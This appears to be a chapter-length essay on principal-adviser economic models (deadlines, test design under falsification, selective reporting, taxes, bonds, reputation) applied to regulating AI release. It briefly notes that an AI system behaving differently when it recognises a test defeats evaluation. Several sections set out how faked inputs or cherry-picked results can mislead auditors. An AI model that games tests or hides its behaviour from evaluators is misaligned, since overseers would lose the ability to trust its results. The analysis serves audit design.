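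A deadline of this kind is dangerous if a bad release does great harm. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the first set, except that the loss from a bad release is ten times as large relative to the gain, so that $V = 0.2$. Every deadline up to $t^*$ now gives the principal a negative expected payoff. Without a deadline, her expected payoff is still positive, because she releases only after good news. Escobar and Zhang prove that the best rule has no deadline whenever $V$ is low enough. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which loses a great deal if it approves a harmful drug and should therefore keep its reviews long.

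Some launch procedures contain such a deadline implicitly. For example, a company's rule may be to release the system on the planned day unless the safety team has objected. Whether this is dangerous depends on why the team hasn't objected.

### When silence is reassuring

In safety testing, unlike in the worked case, bad news often arrives faster than good news ($\lambda_0 > \lambda_1$). Testers can find a serious flaw in an afternoon, but a single result rarely proves that a system is safe. Each week without news therefore makes both sides more confident in the system. Escobar and Zhang show that the best rule in this case always has a finite deadline, and that delays still shrink as it approaches.

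If the two rates in the worked case are swapped, a principal who could watch the tests herself would release after about six weeks in which nothing turned up. When only the adviser sees the tests, the best deadline is about five weeks, because a longer one would mean longer delays for good news. If the loss from a bad release is again ten times as large, the deadline moves out to almost nine months. So a fixed testing period can be sensible for a dangerous system, provided that its length reflects the possible harm and the tests would find the flaw.

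The second condition is easy to overlook. In the main model, learning takes the adviser no effort, so it always looks. An understaffed testing team may have found nothing because it has barely started, which makes its silence much less reassuring. The 2019 version of the paper covers the case where learning takes effort that the principal can't check. In that version, delays and deadlines can still motivate the adviser to learn and report truthfully, though the incentive problem is more severe.

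### When readiness is drawn afresh

The principal needs none of these precautions in one kind of stopping problem. *Incentive compatibility in sender-receiver stopping games* (Aradhye, Flesch and colleagues, 2020) studies a model in which a new state between 0 and 1 is drawn at random in every period, independently of earlier ones. The adviser sees the state and recommends stopping or continuing, while the principal sees only the recommendation. Both gain more from stopping in a higher state, but they may value the states very differently.

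If both sides are patient enough and there is a last period, the principal responds to the advice in only one equilibrium, and in it she always follows the advice. The adviser recommends stopping whenever the current state is worth more to it than continuing, so it gets its best possible payoff whatever her preferences are.

A three-period example with no discounting shows why she accepts this. Stopping in state $x$ pays the adviser $x$ and the principal $x^2$, so she cares relatively more about very high states. In the first period the adviser recommends stopping if the state is above 0.625, whereas she would prefer a threshold of 0.68. But when she hears "stop", she knows only that the state is between 0.625 and 1. Stopping is then worth 0.67 to her on average, and continuing is worth only 0.46. Over the whole game she expects 0.538 from following the advice, compared with 0.542 if she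 could see the states and decide for herself.

The result here depends mostly on the states being drawn independently. In the running example, the principal could infer the right date from an early-leaning adviser's "release" and wait for it. Here she learns nothing about tomorrow's state from the recommendation, and if she waits, she gives up a good state for a random one. The principal and the adviser also agree about which states are better, and never stopping is the worst outcome for both.

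The last assumption is wrong for a dangerous capability, since releasing a badly flawed system is worse than never releasing it. Flaws also persist from one week to the next. The model fits better when a system is already safe enough and only the launch day is left to choose, because the incident team's load this week may be a poor predictor of next week's.

Patience also matters. When future payoffs are heavily discounted, the principal may prefer to stop even when the adviser tells her to continue, and Aradhye and colleagues show that some games then have no equilibrium in which she responds to advice. Infinite patience also fails when there is no last period, because an adviser whom the principal always obeys can always gain by waiting for a slightly better state.

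### Completion that the adviser can fake

An adviser that says a system is ready usually has to show something, such as a finished safeguard or a set of passed tests. *Make it 'til you fake it* (Boleslavsky and Taylor, 2024) studies an agent whose real project takes an uncertain amount of time, but who may be able to produce a convincing fake immediately at some cost. An ethical agent submits only real work, while a strategic one may submit either, and the principal doesn't know which type she faces.

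If the principal approved everything, an impatient strategic agent would submit a fake on the first day. If she rejected every early submission, nobody would fake one, and she would be rejecting real work. The only equilibrium therefore begins with what Boleslavsky and Taylor call a phase of doubt, in which the strategic agent fakes at random times and the principal approves at random. She is willing to randomize only if approving and rejecting are equally good for her, so early submissions are worth nothing to her on average, and she benefits only from those that arrive after the phase of doubt.

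Handing the approval decision to someone more cautious can help the principal. Suppose she gains 1 from a real project and loses 1 from a fake. She is indifferent between approving and rejecting when half of the submissions are fake, so in the phase of doubt half of them will be. A proxy who gains 1 from a real project but loses 3 from a fake is indifferent when only a quarter are fake. If the proxy decides, the agent has to fake less often, and each approval is then worth $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ to the principal on average. So a chief executive may do better, even by her own standards, if she gives the final sign-off to a safety officer who worries more about accidents than she does.

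An occasional costly test before approval also helps, because the agent gains less from faking when the principal may catch it. The best frequency of testing may first rise and then fall.

If the principal can commit fully, she picks one date on which she will approve a submission, and the strategic agent waits until then to submit its fake. She then knows that anything submitted earlier is real, but she still has to reject some of it, because otherwise the agent would submit its fake sooner. As with Escobar and Zhang's delays, she has to treat true claims badly to deter false ones.

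However, caution is not always desirable in a proxy. *Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) considers an agent that fakes good news because it fears the principal is about to abandon the project. This agent has no private knowledge of the project's value and would also like to see real news, so it has no reason to fake while there is plenty of time left. Early news is therefore completely reliable if the probability of a manipulative agent is not too high. Distortion begins at a "soft deadline". After that, the agent may fake and the principal may give up at any moment, until a "hard deadline" when she is certain to stop.

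Here the helpful intermediary has preferences between the principal's and the agent's. Being less eager to cancel than the principal, the intermediary puts less pressure on the agent, which postpones the soft deadline. The principal can also gain by promising to accept good news up to the hard deadline, as long as manipulative agents are rare enough.

The choice of proxy therefore depends on why the adviser might cheat. If a developer is in a hurry to launch, the reviewer should be stricter than the principal, and results that come surprisingly early are the most suspicious. If a research team fears cancellation, a stricter reviewer could make things worse, and results that appear just before the review need closer checking.

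### Progress reports that start a clock

A principal may have to decide whether to keep funding a system before it is finished, based only on the team's own account of its progress. Such accounts are often false. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports.

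In their model, a project needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first one, everyone sees the second, and the agent can secretly divert the funding to itself instead of working. If the principal threatened to fire an agent who had made no progress by some date, every agent would report progress.

The best contract asks for no reports until a soft deadline, when the principal asks whether the agent has made the first of the project's two breakthroughs. If the agent says yes, it gets a fairly short hard deadline for finishing the project. This discourages lying, because an agent that falsely says yes would have to make both breakthroughs in the time meant for one. If the agent says no, it goes on probation, and the principal ends the project at a random time unless the agent reports progress first. An agent that honestly says no still has some chance of finishing, while the risk of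 termination gives it a reason to work and to report a real breakthrough promptly.

Green and Taylor also find that the principal gains by making a progress report slightly burdensome to submit, so some paperwork can be useful even when it adds no information. The principal does worse if she keeps the agent from seeing its own progress.

The random ending is the hardest part to carry out. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, the sponsor responds to late setbacks by randomizing between cancelling the project and extending it. A sponsor who can't commit to randomizing gives the contractor more time instead. A company that has already spent heavily on an AI model would probably also grant more time.

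For release decisions, the useful part of Green and Taylor's model is that a claim of progress sets a deadline. A developer that reports working safeguards could have six weeks to get the system through an outside evaluation, and lose its place in the approval queue if it fails. This works only if the principal can observe the last step. In the model, everyone can see when the second breakthrough completes the project, but an AI system's safety can't be observed directly, so the outside evaluation would have to be good enough to take the place of that breakthrough.

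## Tests, audits and limited releases

A principal relies less on her adviser's word if she can see its tests. For example, she can watch a testing team attack the safeguards and count how many attacks get through. When she has only the adviser's word, she learns more from an adviser biased toward late deployment than from one biased toward early deployment. The opposite can be true when the adviser chooses the tests but must show her every result.

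*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) shows this in a version of the option model. The principal again receives $\theta X - I$ from release, but the quality $\theta$ is now either high or low, and at the start neither side knows which. At any moment the adviser can run a test of any accuracy at no cost. The principal sees the test's design and result, then releases or waits. Neither side can commit to future actions, so the adviser can't credibly promise a better test next month.

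### Evidence in small amounts

Orlov and colleagues explain the late-bias case with two periods. The numbers below are added for illustration and assume a fixed market, whereas the market in the paper changes between the periods. Suppose the principal gains 1 from releasing a ready system and loses 1 from releasing a flawed one, and both sides think the system is ready with probability 60%. A payoff in the second period is worth 20% less to her than one in the first. The adviser doesn't want release in either period.

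In the second period, the principal believes the system is 60% likely to be ready. Without a test she would release it, with an expected payoff of 0.2. The adviser therefore runs a test that proves readiness in only a third of the cases where the system is ready. The test proves readiness 20% of the time, and she then releases the system. Otherwise her belief falls to exactly 50%, where release has an expected payoff of zero, and she holds back. Her overall expected payoff is still 0.2.

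In the first period she foresees all this. Waiting is worth $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ to her, so she is about to release. The adviser immediately runs the same test, and if it proves nothing, she waits and the adviser stays silent from then on. The chance of release drops from 100% to 20%, and she is no better off than if nobody had run any tests.

Suppose the adviser values each period without release equally. It would do better if it could commit to a second-period test that proves readiness 25% of the time. Waiting would then be worth $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ to her, so she would be willing to wait, and the adviser would expect 1.75 periods without release instead of 1.6. But she doesn't believe such a promise, because the adviser would prefer the 20% test once the second period arrived.

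If the adviser objects only to release in the first period and agrees with her about the second, it will willingly run a perfect test in the second period. She expects 0.6 from waiting for that test, worth 0.48 today, so she waits without any test in the first period. In this case she gains from the adviser's evidence.

The full model combines the two cases, and what happens depends on how confident the principal is at the start. If she has enough doubt, she waits until the market reaches the adviser's preferred threshold, where it reveals everything. If she is more confident, the adviser reveals small amounts of evidence whenever she is about to act. Each time, it either proves that the quality is high, and she releases, or her confidence slips slightly. Once she is doubtful enough, the adviser goes quiet until its own threshold. When a low-quality project is worth nothing, the belief $y^*$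 that separates the two cases satisfies

$$(y^*)^{\beta-1} = \left(1+\beta\,\frac{|b|}{I}\right)\left(1+\frac{|b|}{I}\right)^{-\beta},$$

which gives these values with the earlier market parameters.

| Adviser's bias as a share of cost | Principal waits for full disclosure if her belief in high quality is below |
|---|---|
| 25% | 96% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 100% | 75% |
| 200% | 55% |

A principal who is already nearly sure gains least from tests run by an adviser that prefers to deploy late. Orlov and colleagues suggest treating a long run of inconclusive tests as a possible sign of trouble, since an adviser that wanted to inform her could have run a better test.

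### Everything at once

Orlov and colleagues find an equilibrium in which an adviser that wants an early release runs a perfect test immediately. The principal refuses to release until she knows the quality, or until the market is so strong that even a low-quality project should go ahead. She loses nothing by refusing, because she expects the test in the next instant. The adviser can't speed up the release of a low-quality project, but it can bring forward the release of a high-quality one by proving its quality. The principal ends up with the timing she would choose if she knew everything. When the adviser could only talk and had a bias of 25% of the cost, she got 91.5% of the value she gets with that timing.

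The adviser would rather reveal less. With the payoffs of the two-period example and a starting belief of 40%, a test that passes every ready system and two thirds of the flawed ones would leave her belief at 50% after a pass, just enough for her to release. She would release 80% of the time, although only 40% of the systems are ready. But this works only if the adviser can commit to running no more tests. In the full model, the market might weaken a moment later, and the adviser would then run another test to make her willing to release again. She prefers to wait for that test, so the adviser has to reveal more, and sooner.

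The ability to run tests can therefore hurt an eager adviser, because some principals who would otherwise release the system at once will wait for a result that may be bad.

This depends on the next test following almost immediately. In the two-period example, where the market is fixed and the tests come in separate rounds, the adviser succeeds with its lenient test. A regulator who announces a final round of testing gives an eager developer the same opportunity.

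| | Talk alone | Tests whose results the adviser must show |
|---|---|---|
| Small late bias | Accurate, at the adviser's preferred time | The same |
| Large late bias | Of no use to the principal | Small amounts of evidence, which may leave her no better off |
| Early bias | Broad ranges | Everything at once, if the next test is always close |

Orlov and colleagues argue that the same outcomes can still occur if the adviser secretly knows the quality from the start, as long as the principal draws conclusions only from the test results and not from the adviser's choice of test. They also assume that a perfect test exists. Many AI risks have no such test, so a developer that reveals everything it can learn from its tests may still leave a regulator unsure.

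### News the adviser doesn't control

The principal may also learn the truth from someone else, such as an outside researcher. Grenadier and colleagues show that this possibility makes an adviser that prefers a later release speak sooner, because news that arrives while the adviser waits could trigger a release just after the market has dipped.

Outside news has a fairly small effect on when the adviser speaks. With the earlier parameters and a late bias of 25% of the cost, an adviser without outside news speaks when the market is 25% above the principal's ideal threshold. If news arrives on average once every two years, the adviser's optimal threshold falls to about 21% above the principal's, and if it arrives every six months, to about 17%. In the running example, where nothing fluctuates, the adviser wouldn't speak any sooner. News that arrived after the right date would bring release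 forward only to the moment the news arrived, so the adviser would lose nothing by having waited. Most of the benefit probably comes from the news itself rather than from earlier advice.

News about something other than readiness can make an adviser less informative. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, Jain and Roy (2026) consider a principal who can commission a public study before asking for advice. In their example, a manufacturer studies future demand and then asks a regional manager about local conditions. If the study finds good demand, the manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, so her advice becomes less credible. Similarly, a regulator might publish a study of how close rival developers are before asking a developer whether its model is ready. If having a close rival makes the developer much more eager to deploy than the regulator is, a study that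 finds one widens their disagreement.

The study can change how the disagreement is spread over its possible findings, but not the average disagreement. In Jain and Roy's main example, converted to the units of the running example, the bias is either about one week or about thirteen and a half weeks, and averages about four. A study that fully revealed the bias would allow five different reports if it were small and none if it were large. The best study deliberately leaves some doubt about the bias, and allows four reports after one finding and two after the other. It lowers the principal's loss by about 6% compared with full revelation, even though she forecasts demand less well.

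A principal who can keep the raw data and publish only broad categories loses no accuracy in her own forecast, but she must choose the categories before she sees the data. Gains from these vaguer studies are modest, at most about 12% across the cases Jain and Roy computed, and they disappear if the two sides fall into babbling. In the main example, committing to a cap on the manager's discretion cuts the loss by about 72%, and the study is then no longer worth running. The model covers a single decision, so it doesn't show how a study would affect an adviser the principal consults every week. A regulator that can enforce an earliest release date should probably do that before working on the wording of its market studies.

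### When the adviser can fake the input

Carmakers have beaten emissions tests with software that cleaned up the exhaust only while a test was running. The tests accurately measured cars that behaved differently on the road. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a regulator should design a test when she knows that the applicant can, at a cost, manipulate what it measures.

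They propose setting the pass mark above the true standard. Suppose that a system's safety is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 2, and that the regulator wants to approve systems at 0 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the developer. Making a system look safer by a distance $x$ costs the developer $\gamma x/(1+x)$, where $\gamma$ measures how hard faking is. With $\gamma = 2$, faking one unit costs exactly 1. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 1, a developer whose system is at 0 breaks even by faking a pass, and developers with worse systems would lose by it. Every ready system therefore passes and every unready one fails, although the ready systems below 1 pass only by faking.

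When faking is cheaper, no pass mark works this well. The table gives the best test in each case.

| Difficulty of faking ($\gamma$) | Pass mark | Chance that a ready system passes | Chance that a system just below the true standard passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | None helps | 0% | 0% |

In the middle rows, the regulator sets the highest possible pass mark and approves some failing systems at random, so that their developers gain less from faking. At $\gamma = 1.3$, a plain cut-off at 2 would let the developer of any system above −1.33 guarantee a pass by faking. For a dangerous capability, approving failing systems at random would be hard to defend, and making faking more expensive seems better. In the last row, faking is free, so the test reveals nothing, and the regulator rejects every system because the average one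 is unsafe.

A test's usefulness depends on how hard it is to fake relative to the value of approval. A test that was good enough for a minor product may therefore be inadequate for a model worth billions, even if faking it is just as hard. An AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test may be close to the case in the last row.

The high pass mark also penalises honest developers. With $\gamma = 2$, a system at 0.5 is ready, but its developer has to exaggerate to be sure of approval. A developer that refuses to exaggerate passes only a third of the time under the main version of the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test always makes some ready applicants exaggerate, so relaxing the rule for honest developers would let more unsafe systems through.

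The regulator can do better if she can detect how much faking went on, because she can then discount a good result in proportion, which further discourages faking. To make full use of detection, she needs a test with more than two possible results, since a pass or fail leaves her little to discount. When nothing else discourages faking, she can learn from the test only if she can detect it.

### When the adviser chooses which results to show

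Even genuine results can mislead if the adviser picks which ones to show. In *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, Bird and Frug (2026) consider an adviser that runs two independent tests every period, forever, and must report exactly one result each time. It can't fake results. Whether the principal eventually learns the truth depends on how accurate the tests are.

Suppose a system takes two tests, each of which gives the right answer 60% of the time, and an adviser shows the principal one of the results. A ready system passes both tests 36% of the time, a flawed one passes both 16% of the time, and either gets one pass and one fail 48% of the time. In these mixed cases, an adviser that knows the system is ready can show the pass about 29% of the time, and one that knows it is flawed can show the pass about 71% of the time. The principal then sees a pass half the time whether or not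 the system is ready, so she can't learn which it is from the results, even if they are all true and she reads them for years.

If the tests are 80% accurate, the adviser cannot make a flawed system's long-run record match a ready system's. A ready system passes both tests 64% of the time, so its adviser must show a pass at least that often. A flawed system passes at least one test only 36% of the time, so its adviser can show a pass at most that often. The records can match only if the tests' accuracy is at most $1/\sqrt2$, or about 71%.

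By the same reasoning, an adviser that runs $n$ tests and shows only one can hide the truth if each test's accuracy is at or below the threshold $(1/2)^{1/n}$.

| Tests run for each result shown | Accuracy each test must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 93% |

If the principal chooses at random which test result she sees, she will eventually learn the truth as long as the test is more than 50% accurate. A rule about which run counts may therefore help her more than a better test would, and it probably costs less.

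A higher pass mark doesn't solve this problem. Bird and Frug describe a politician who will act only once she is 95% sure which of two reforms is right, and an official who wants no reform. At first neither of them knows which is right. The official shows her one of the two results at random for seven periods and learns from the other. By then the official knows enough to make every later report uninformative, and the politician's confidence cannot have risen above 94.5%. A safety team that wanted to prevent a release could use a 95% pass mark in the same way.

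An eager developer can exploit selective reporting too. Suppose a regulator renews a model's licence each month if she thinks the model is at least 50% likely to be sound, and she initially thinks it is 30% likely. If she learned which models were sound, she would eventually renew 30% of licences. With two tests a month, each 60% accurate, Bird and Frug's result implies that the share renewed can come close to 60%, including the licences of about three in seven flawed models. Roughly, the developer reports its best results until the regulator is convinced, then makes its reports uninformative so that she never changes her mind.

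### Limited release as a test

Some flaws appear only in use. A principal can look for them by first releasing a system to a few users, accepting a small part of the possible harm in exchange for information. Suppose a system is ready with probability 90%, releasing a ready system gains her 1, and releasing a flawed one loses her 10. Full release then has an expected value of $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so without more information she would hold the system back.

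A trial with a twentieth of the users would cost her 0.5 if the system is flawed, or 0.05 on average. Suppose the users would expose a flaw 80% of the time, and that the delay takes 5% off everything that follows. After a clean trial she is about 98% sure, and releases. Ignoring any gains during the trial, her expected payoff is

$$0.95 \times (0.9 - 0.02 \times 10) - 0.05 \approx 0.62.$$

The trial is this valuable only if users are likely to find the flaw and harm during the trial stays limited. If she admits only trusted partners who never try to misuse the system, they might expose a flaw only 10% of the time. Full release after a clean trial would then be worth nothing on average, and she would have given up 0.05 to learn almost nothing. If users can download the model's weights, or can do most of the possible damage during the trial, she may incur the full expected loss of 1, and her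 payoff falls to about −0.34. Even with a hosted model, ending a limited release prevents only the harm that depends on continued access.

A trial can also reverse the adviser's bias, because a developer eager to release a system will usually be slow to withdraw it. Orlov and colleagues apply their model to drug recalls, where the regulator decides when to take a drug off the market and the manufacturer wants her to wait. When the two disagree strongly, the manufacturer first runs noisy tests with little chance of finding harm. If evidence of harm keeps accumulating, it eventually runs a highly informative test and withdraws the drug voluntarily if the test confirms the problem. By the same reasoning, a developer that disclosed everything before launch may provide evidence only gradually afterwards.

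It might help to let access expire unless the principal renews it, because the developer would then have to persuade her to act rather than wait. But the model doesn't cover repeated renewals, and Bird and Frug's licence example shows how a developer could exploit them. The principal would still need to choose which results she sees.

### Who does the checking

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. Illinois will require outside audits of AI developers from 2028.

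An embedded evaluator could help counter selective reporting if it sees every test run, including those the company would have left out. It could also notice when a company has prepared a model specially for a test, the kind of detection Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend. The evaluator can provide neither benefit if the company decides what it sees or what it may tell others. For a test before release, it matters more that the company submits the same model, with the same safeguards, that it later deploys.

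Hiring an outside tester doesn't by itself make the evidence independent. Orlov and colleagues point out that drug companies can gain from outsourcing trials to contract research organisations, because this commits them to future tests that they couldn't credibly promise to run themselves. They predict that outsourced trials are more informative than in-house ones but come much later. A developer trying to avoid withdrawing a model could likewise commission an outside evaluation and ask the regulator to wait for the results.

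A company can't cancel a legally required audit when the results look bad. But an auditor who reads only the results the company selects could be misled for years, even if no one fakes anything. If Illinois's auditors can choose which runs to examine and repeat some of them without warning, even fairly inaccurate tests should eventually reveal a flawed system.

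## Payments, penalties, reputation and second advisers

The arrangements so far control when the adviser speaks, which dates it can choose and which results it must show. The principal can also try to change the adviser's preferences by paying or charging it, or rely on it less by asking someone else.

### Charging for an early release

Take the early-leaning adviser in the running example, and suppose that release at date $t$ costs it a fee of $2d(2-t)$. At $d = 1/8$ the fee is 0.25 for release after one year and falls steadily to zero for release after two, in the same units as the losses. The adviser now chooses its preferred date to minimize

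$$(t - \theta + d)^2 + 2d(2-t),$$

and the derivative of this with respect to $t$ is $2(t-\theta)$, which is zero at the right date. The fee removes the bias, so even a single report can reveal the exact date, and the principal's expected loss falls from 0.0365 to zero.

If the principal keeps the fee, she gains from earlier releases, so her own preferred date moves to $\theta - d$ and she and the adviser disagree again. A regulator funded by release fees would have this problem. If nobody receives the fee, the adviser's expected loss rises to 0.141, compared with 0.052 when it gives a single report and pays nothing. A third party could collect the fee and refund 0.125 whatever the date. The adviser's expected loss would then be only 0.016, and it would still want release on the right date.

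Escobar and Zhang get an equally strong result for an adviser that is still learning. In the worked case from their model, the adviser wanted immediate release and the principal wanted to wait for good news. A charge of about 0.36 on release makes the adviser just willing to wait too, so the principal can act on good news at once. She can also charge an entry fee of about 1.64, the adviser's entire expected gain, and her total payoff is 2.70.

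This is a complete solution only in the sense that it maximizes the two sides' combined payoff. The proof assumes that waiting for good news is jointly best, which is false in the worked case. Immediate release is worth 2.0 to the adviser and 0.8 to the principal, or 2.8 together. A principal who could charge any price would do best to sell the adviser permission to release without testing for 2.0. If a bad release also harms people outside the deal, free bargaining between a developer and its overseer could leave those people worse off.

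### Why paying the adviser rarely pays

Grenadier and colleagues reach a much less hopeful conclusion. In their model, the principal can promise a fixed sum on release to an adviser who favors releasing late. A payment of half the bias would align their interests, because it makes release more attractive to the adviser and less attractive to the principal. With the earlier market parameters and a bias of 25% of the project's cost, that payment is an eighth of the cost. By their formulas, it would leave the principal with 88% of the value she would get if she knew the quality and paid nothing. She gets 95.5% if she pays nothing and accepts the late advice.

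She loses little from the delay but has to pay the bonus in full every time, so the best bonus is always too small to remove the conflict. It is zero unless the bias exceeds $I/(\beta-1)$, which is about 92% of the cost at these parameters.

For an adviser who favors early release, the equivalent is a steady payment until release. Offsetting a bias of 25% would take payments of about 1.9% of the project's cost per year. If the market starts far enough below the release threshold, the decision-maker would have to pay for so long that she is better off offering nothing.

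Orlov and colleagues, whose adviser controls the tests, also report that the principal's best bonus for release is zero, even though a bonus could align preferences. These results are consistent with Escobar and Zhang's because the models allow different payments. In Escobar and Zhang's model, money can flow in both directions and the two sides sign the contract before either knows anything, so the principal can recover the cost of any incentive through the entry fee. In the models of Orlov and colleagues and Grenadier and colleagues, only the principal can pay the adviser. Grenadier and colleagues' adviser also already knows the quality.

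A regulator who can charge developers is in a better position than a chief executive who can only offer her safety team a bonus. Grenadier and colleagues add two practical reasons for ruling out payments. The law forbids them in some settings, such as government, and a contract that set a payment for every decision an employee might make would be too costly to write.

Existing pay can also create the bias. In one of Grenadier and colleagues' interpretations, the principal and the adviser share both the project's value and its costs. If a research team holds 10% of the value but bears only 8% of the cost, its cost relative to its share of the value is about 22% lower than the principal's, so it leans towards deploying early. If it bears 12% of the cost, its relative cost is higher by about as much, and it leans towards deploying late. Giving the team more equity therefore makes it more eager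 to deploy unless its share of the costs rises too.

### Making the developer pay for harm

A developer that keeps its revenue while other people suffer most of the damage has this kind of mismatch. The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines when that tax works.

Their model has two periods. In the first, a developer can release its system to everyone or sell it to a limited group of test users. In the second, it decides on full release, using whatever the test revealed. The developer expects less damage than society does, and neither changes its mind until there are test results.

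This illustration ignores the small share of the damage that falls on the developer. Each user gains 1 per period from the system, and the developer charges that amount. The system is either harmless or does 10 in damage to other people per user. Society thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, and the developer thinks 5%. A test on a quarter of the population always reveals whether the system is harmful, and a test on a smaller fraction $m$ does so with probability $2\sqrt m$. The two periods count equally.

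Society expects 4 in damage from each test user for a gain of 1, so the test costs it 3 per user. If the test reveals the truth, there is a 60% chance that the system is harmless and worth 1 per person in the second period. Society therefore wants the test size that maximizes

$$0.6 \times 2\sqrt m - 3m,$$

which is 4% of the population. In this model some testing is always worthwhile when the risk rules out immediate full release, because the first few users reveal the most per head. That depends on damage growing in proportion to the number of users. It could be badly wrong for a system that lets one user cause a catastrophe.

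| Rule for the first period | Users if the developer sees a 5% risk | Users if the developer sees a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | Everyone |
| Tax on actual damage | Everyone | 4% |
| Tax on actual damage, up to the developer's revenue | Everyone | Everyone |
| Tax of 4 per user, the damage society expects | 10% | 4% |
| Tax of 5.75 per user | 4% | 1.6% |
| Limit of 4% on the test | 4% | 4% |

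A tax on actual damage works if the developer shares society's view of the risk. But the optimistic developer expects to pay only 0.5 per user, so it releases the system to everyone.

A tax on *expected* damage, using the regulator's estimate, stops this. But the optimistic developer is 95% sure that the test will lead to a profitable release, so it values the test more than society does and runs one that is too large. The regulator could correct this with a higher tax if she knew the developer's beliefs. If she asks, the developer will pretend to be pessimistic to pay less, and a rate that suits an optimist makes a cautious developer test too little. Guerreiro and colleagues show that when beliefs are private, the best tax per user still leads to the right final release, but generally to the wrong size of test.

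Limited liability weakens taxes further. If the developer can never pay more than it earned from sales, a harmful system costs it 1 per user instead of 10. Even a developer that sees a 40% risk of harm then expects to pay only 0.4 per user, so it releases to everyone. A tax on expected damage still prevents a harmful final release by taking all the revenue. But during the test, the tax can take no more than the revenue, so testing costs the developer almost nothing. In this example, the developer would test on nearly a quarter of the population.

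Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator set the size of the test, then approve or ban the system based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator allows. Limited liability doesn't matter either. They point out that a tax could achieve the same thing if it jumped sharply for any other test size, so the important thing is to fix the size. Many financial regulators already let firms try new products on limited groups of customers in this way.

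The model treats the developer's optimism as an opinion that carries no information. If a developer is confident because it knows its safeguards well, a uniform limit doesn't reflect that knowledge. The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results and that the developer can withdraw the system afterwards, so it doesn't apply to a system whose weights people have downloaded.

### Paying to be believed

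A developer might voluntarily risk a penalty to make its assessment credible. Suppose it earns 4 from a release, and a serious flaw would have a 50% chance of coming to light within a year. The developer offers to forfeit a bond of 10 if one does. If it knows the system is flawed, it expects to lose 5, more than the 4 it would earn, so it won't make the offer. The offer costs it nothing if it knows the system is ready. The regulator therefore learns more from the offer than from a plain "ready".

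Offering the bond reveals the developer's belief about its system. A developer that is 95% sure of its system expects to lose only 0.25 on the bond and will offer it even if the system is flawed. Bonds deter lying but not overconfidence, a weakness they share with the tax on actual damage.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four kinds by when the sender pays:

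- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that is costly to break, such as a promise to test models.
- *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as with licensing requirements or spending on test facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall later, for example through continuing verification of a system.
- *Reducible costs* fall at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. CSET's examples include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

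A developer's action is stronger evidence that its system is ready if the action would hurt the developer more if the system were flawed. Money already spent on a test facility is gone whether or not the system is ready, so the spending shows only that the developer expects to gain at least that much. Ongoing verification is more informative if it is likely to expose a flaw. A public promise is more credible when the penalty for breaking it is heavier, but developers have revised their safety frameworks several times without any obvious heavy penalty. CSET also warns that companies may think about such losses differently from governments, and that officials who lack context may misread the signals.

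### Spending a good reputation

An adviser that expects to be asked again has a reputation to lose, even without a formal penalty. Grenadier and colleagues point to older models, including those of Sobel (1985) and Morris (2001), in which the principal doesn't know the adviser's preferences and infers them from the adviser's earlier messages.

Suppose the principal is a developer with a minor release now and a major one later, which has ten times as much at stake. Each system has a 50% chance of being ready. She gains 1 from the minor release if the system is ready and loses 2 if it is flawed, so without advice she would hold it back. She thinks there is a 60% chance that her adviser always tells the truth and a 40% chance that it is eager, meaning that it gains 1 from the minor release and 10 from the major one whether or not the systems are ready.

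When the major release comes, an eager adviser no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it says "ready" whether or not the system is ready. The principal knows this, but following the advice is still her best choice as long as she thinks the adviser is at least 50% likely to be honest.

Now suppose the minor system has a flaw that would show soon after release. If the eager adviser calls it ready, it gains 1 but loses its influence over the major release, which is worth 10. So it tells the truth. The principal gets perfect advice on the minor release, but she learns nothing about the adviser, because an honest one would have said the same. Her trust stays at 60%, and it would stay there even after twenty minor releases. She expects to gain 1 from the major release, compared with 5 if she knew the adviser was honest.

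Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes an adviser who builds trust by telling the truth and exploits it once enough is at stake. A developer's good record on minor releases is therefore weak evidence about a major one, especially if the developer knew that people were tracking that record.

The eager adviser would still lie about a flawed system if the major release were split into ten stages, because the truth would end the release. But if the flaw appears in the first stage, the adviser gains one stage from the lie instead of ten, and the principal loses 2 instead of 20.

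*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that concern for reputation can also lead an adviser that shares the principal's aims to misreport. Suppose now that flaws take years to appear, so the principal has only the adviser's word. If an eager adviser always said "ready", hearing "ready" about the minor system would reduce the principal's trust from 60% to 43%, and she would ignore the adviser on the major release. A well-meaning adviser who knows that the minor system is ready might therefore call it flawed. The principal would lose 1 now but keep advice worth 5 to her later.

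An eager adviser has the same reason to call a minor system flawed, since it too cares more about the major release. In the resulting equilibrium, both kinds of adviser call every minor system flawed, so the principal learns nothing from them. Morris found that this can happen whenever the later decisions matter enough. By the same reasoning, a safety team suspected of blocking everything may approve a doubtful minor release so that people will take its objection to a major one seriously.

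### Asking a second adviser

A principal who can't tell whether to trust one adviser might consult a second. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study two fully informed experts who speak one after the other, for decisions where timing plays no special role. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the principal never does better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. If their biases are opposed, she always gains from consulting both, and a further round of rebuttal can sometimes get them to reveal everything they know.

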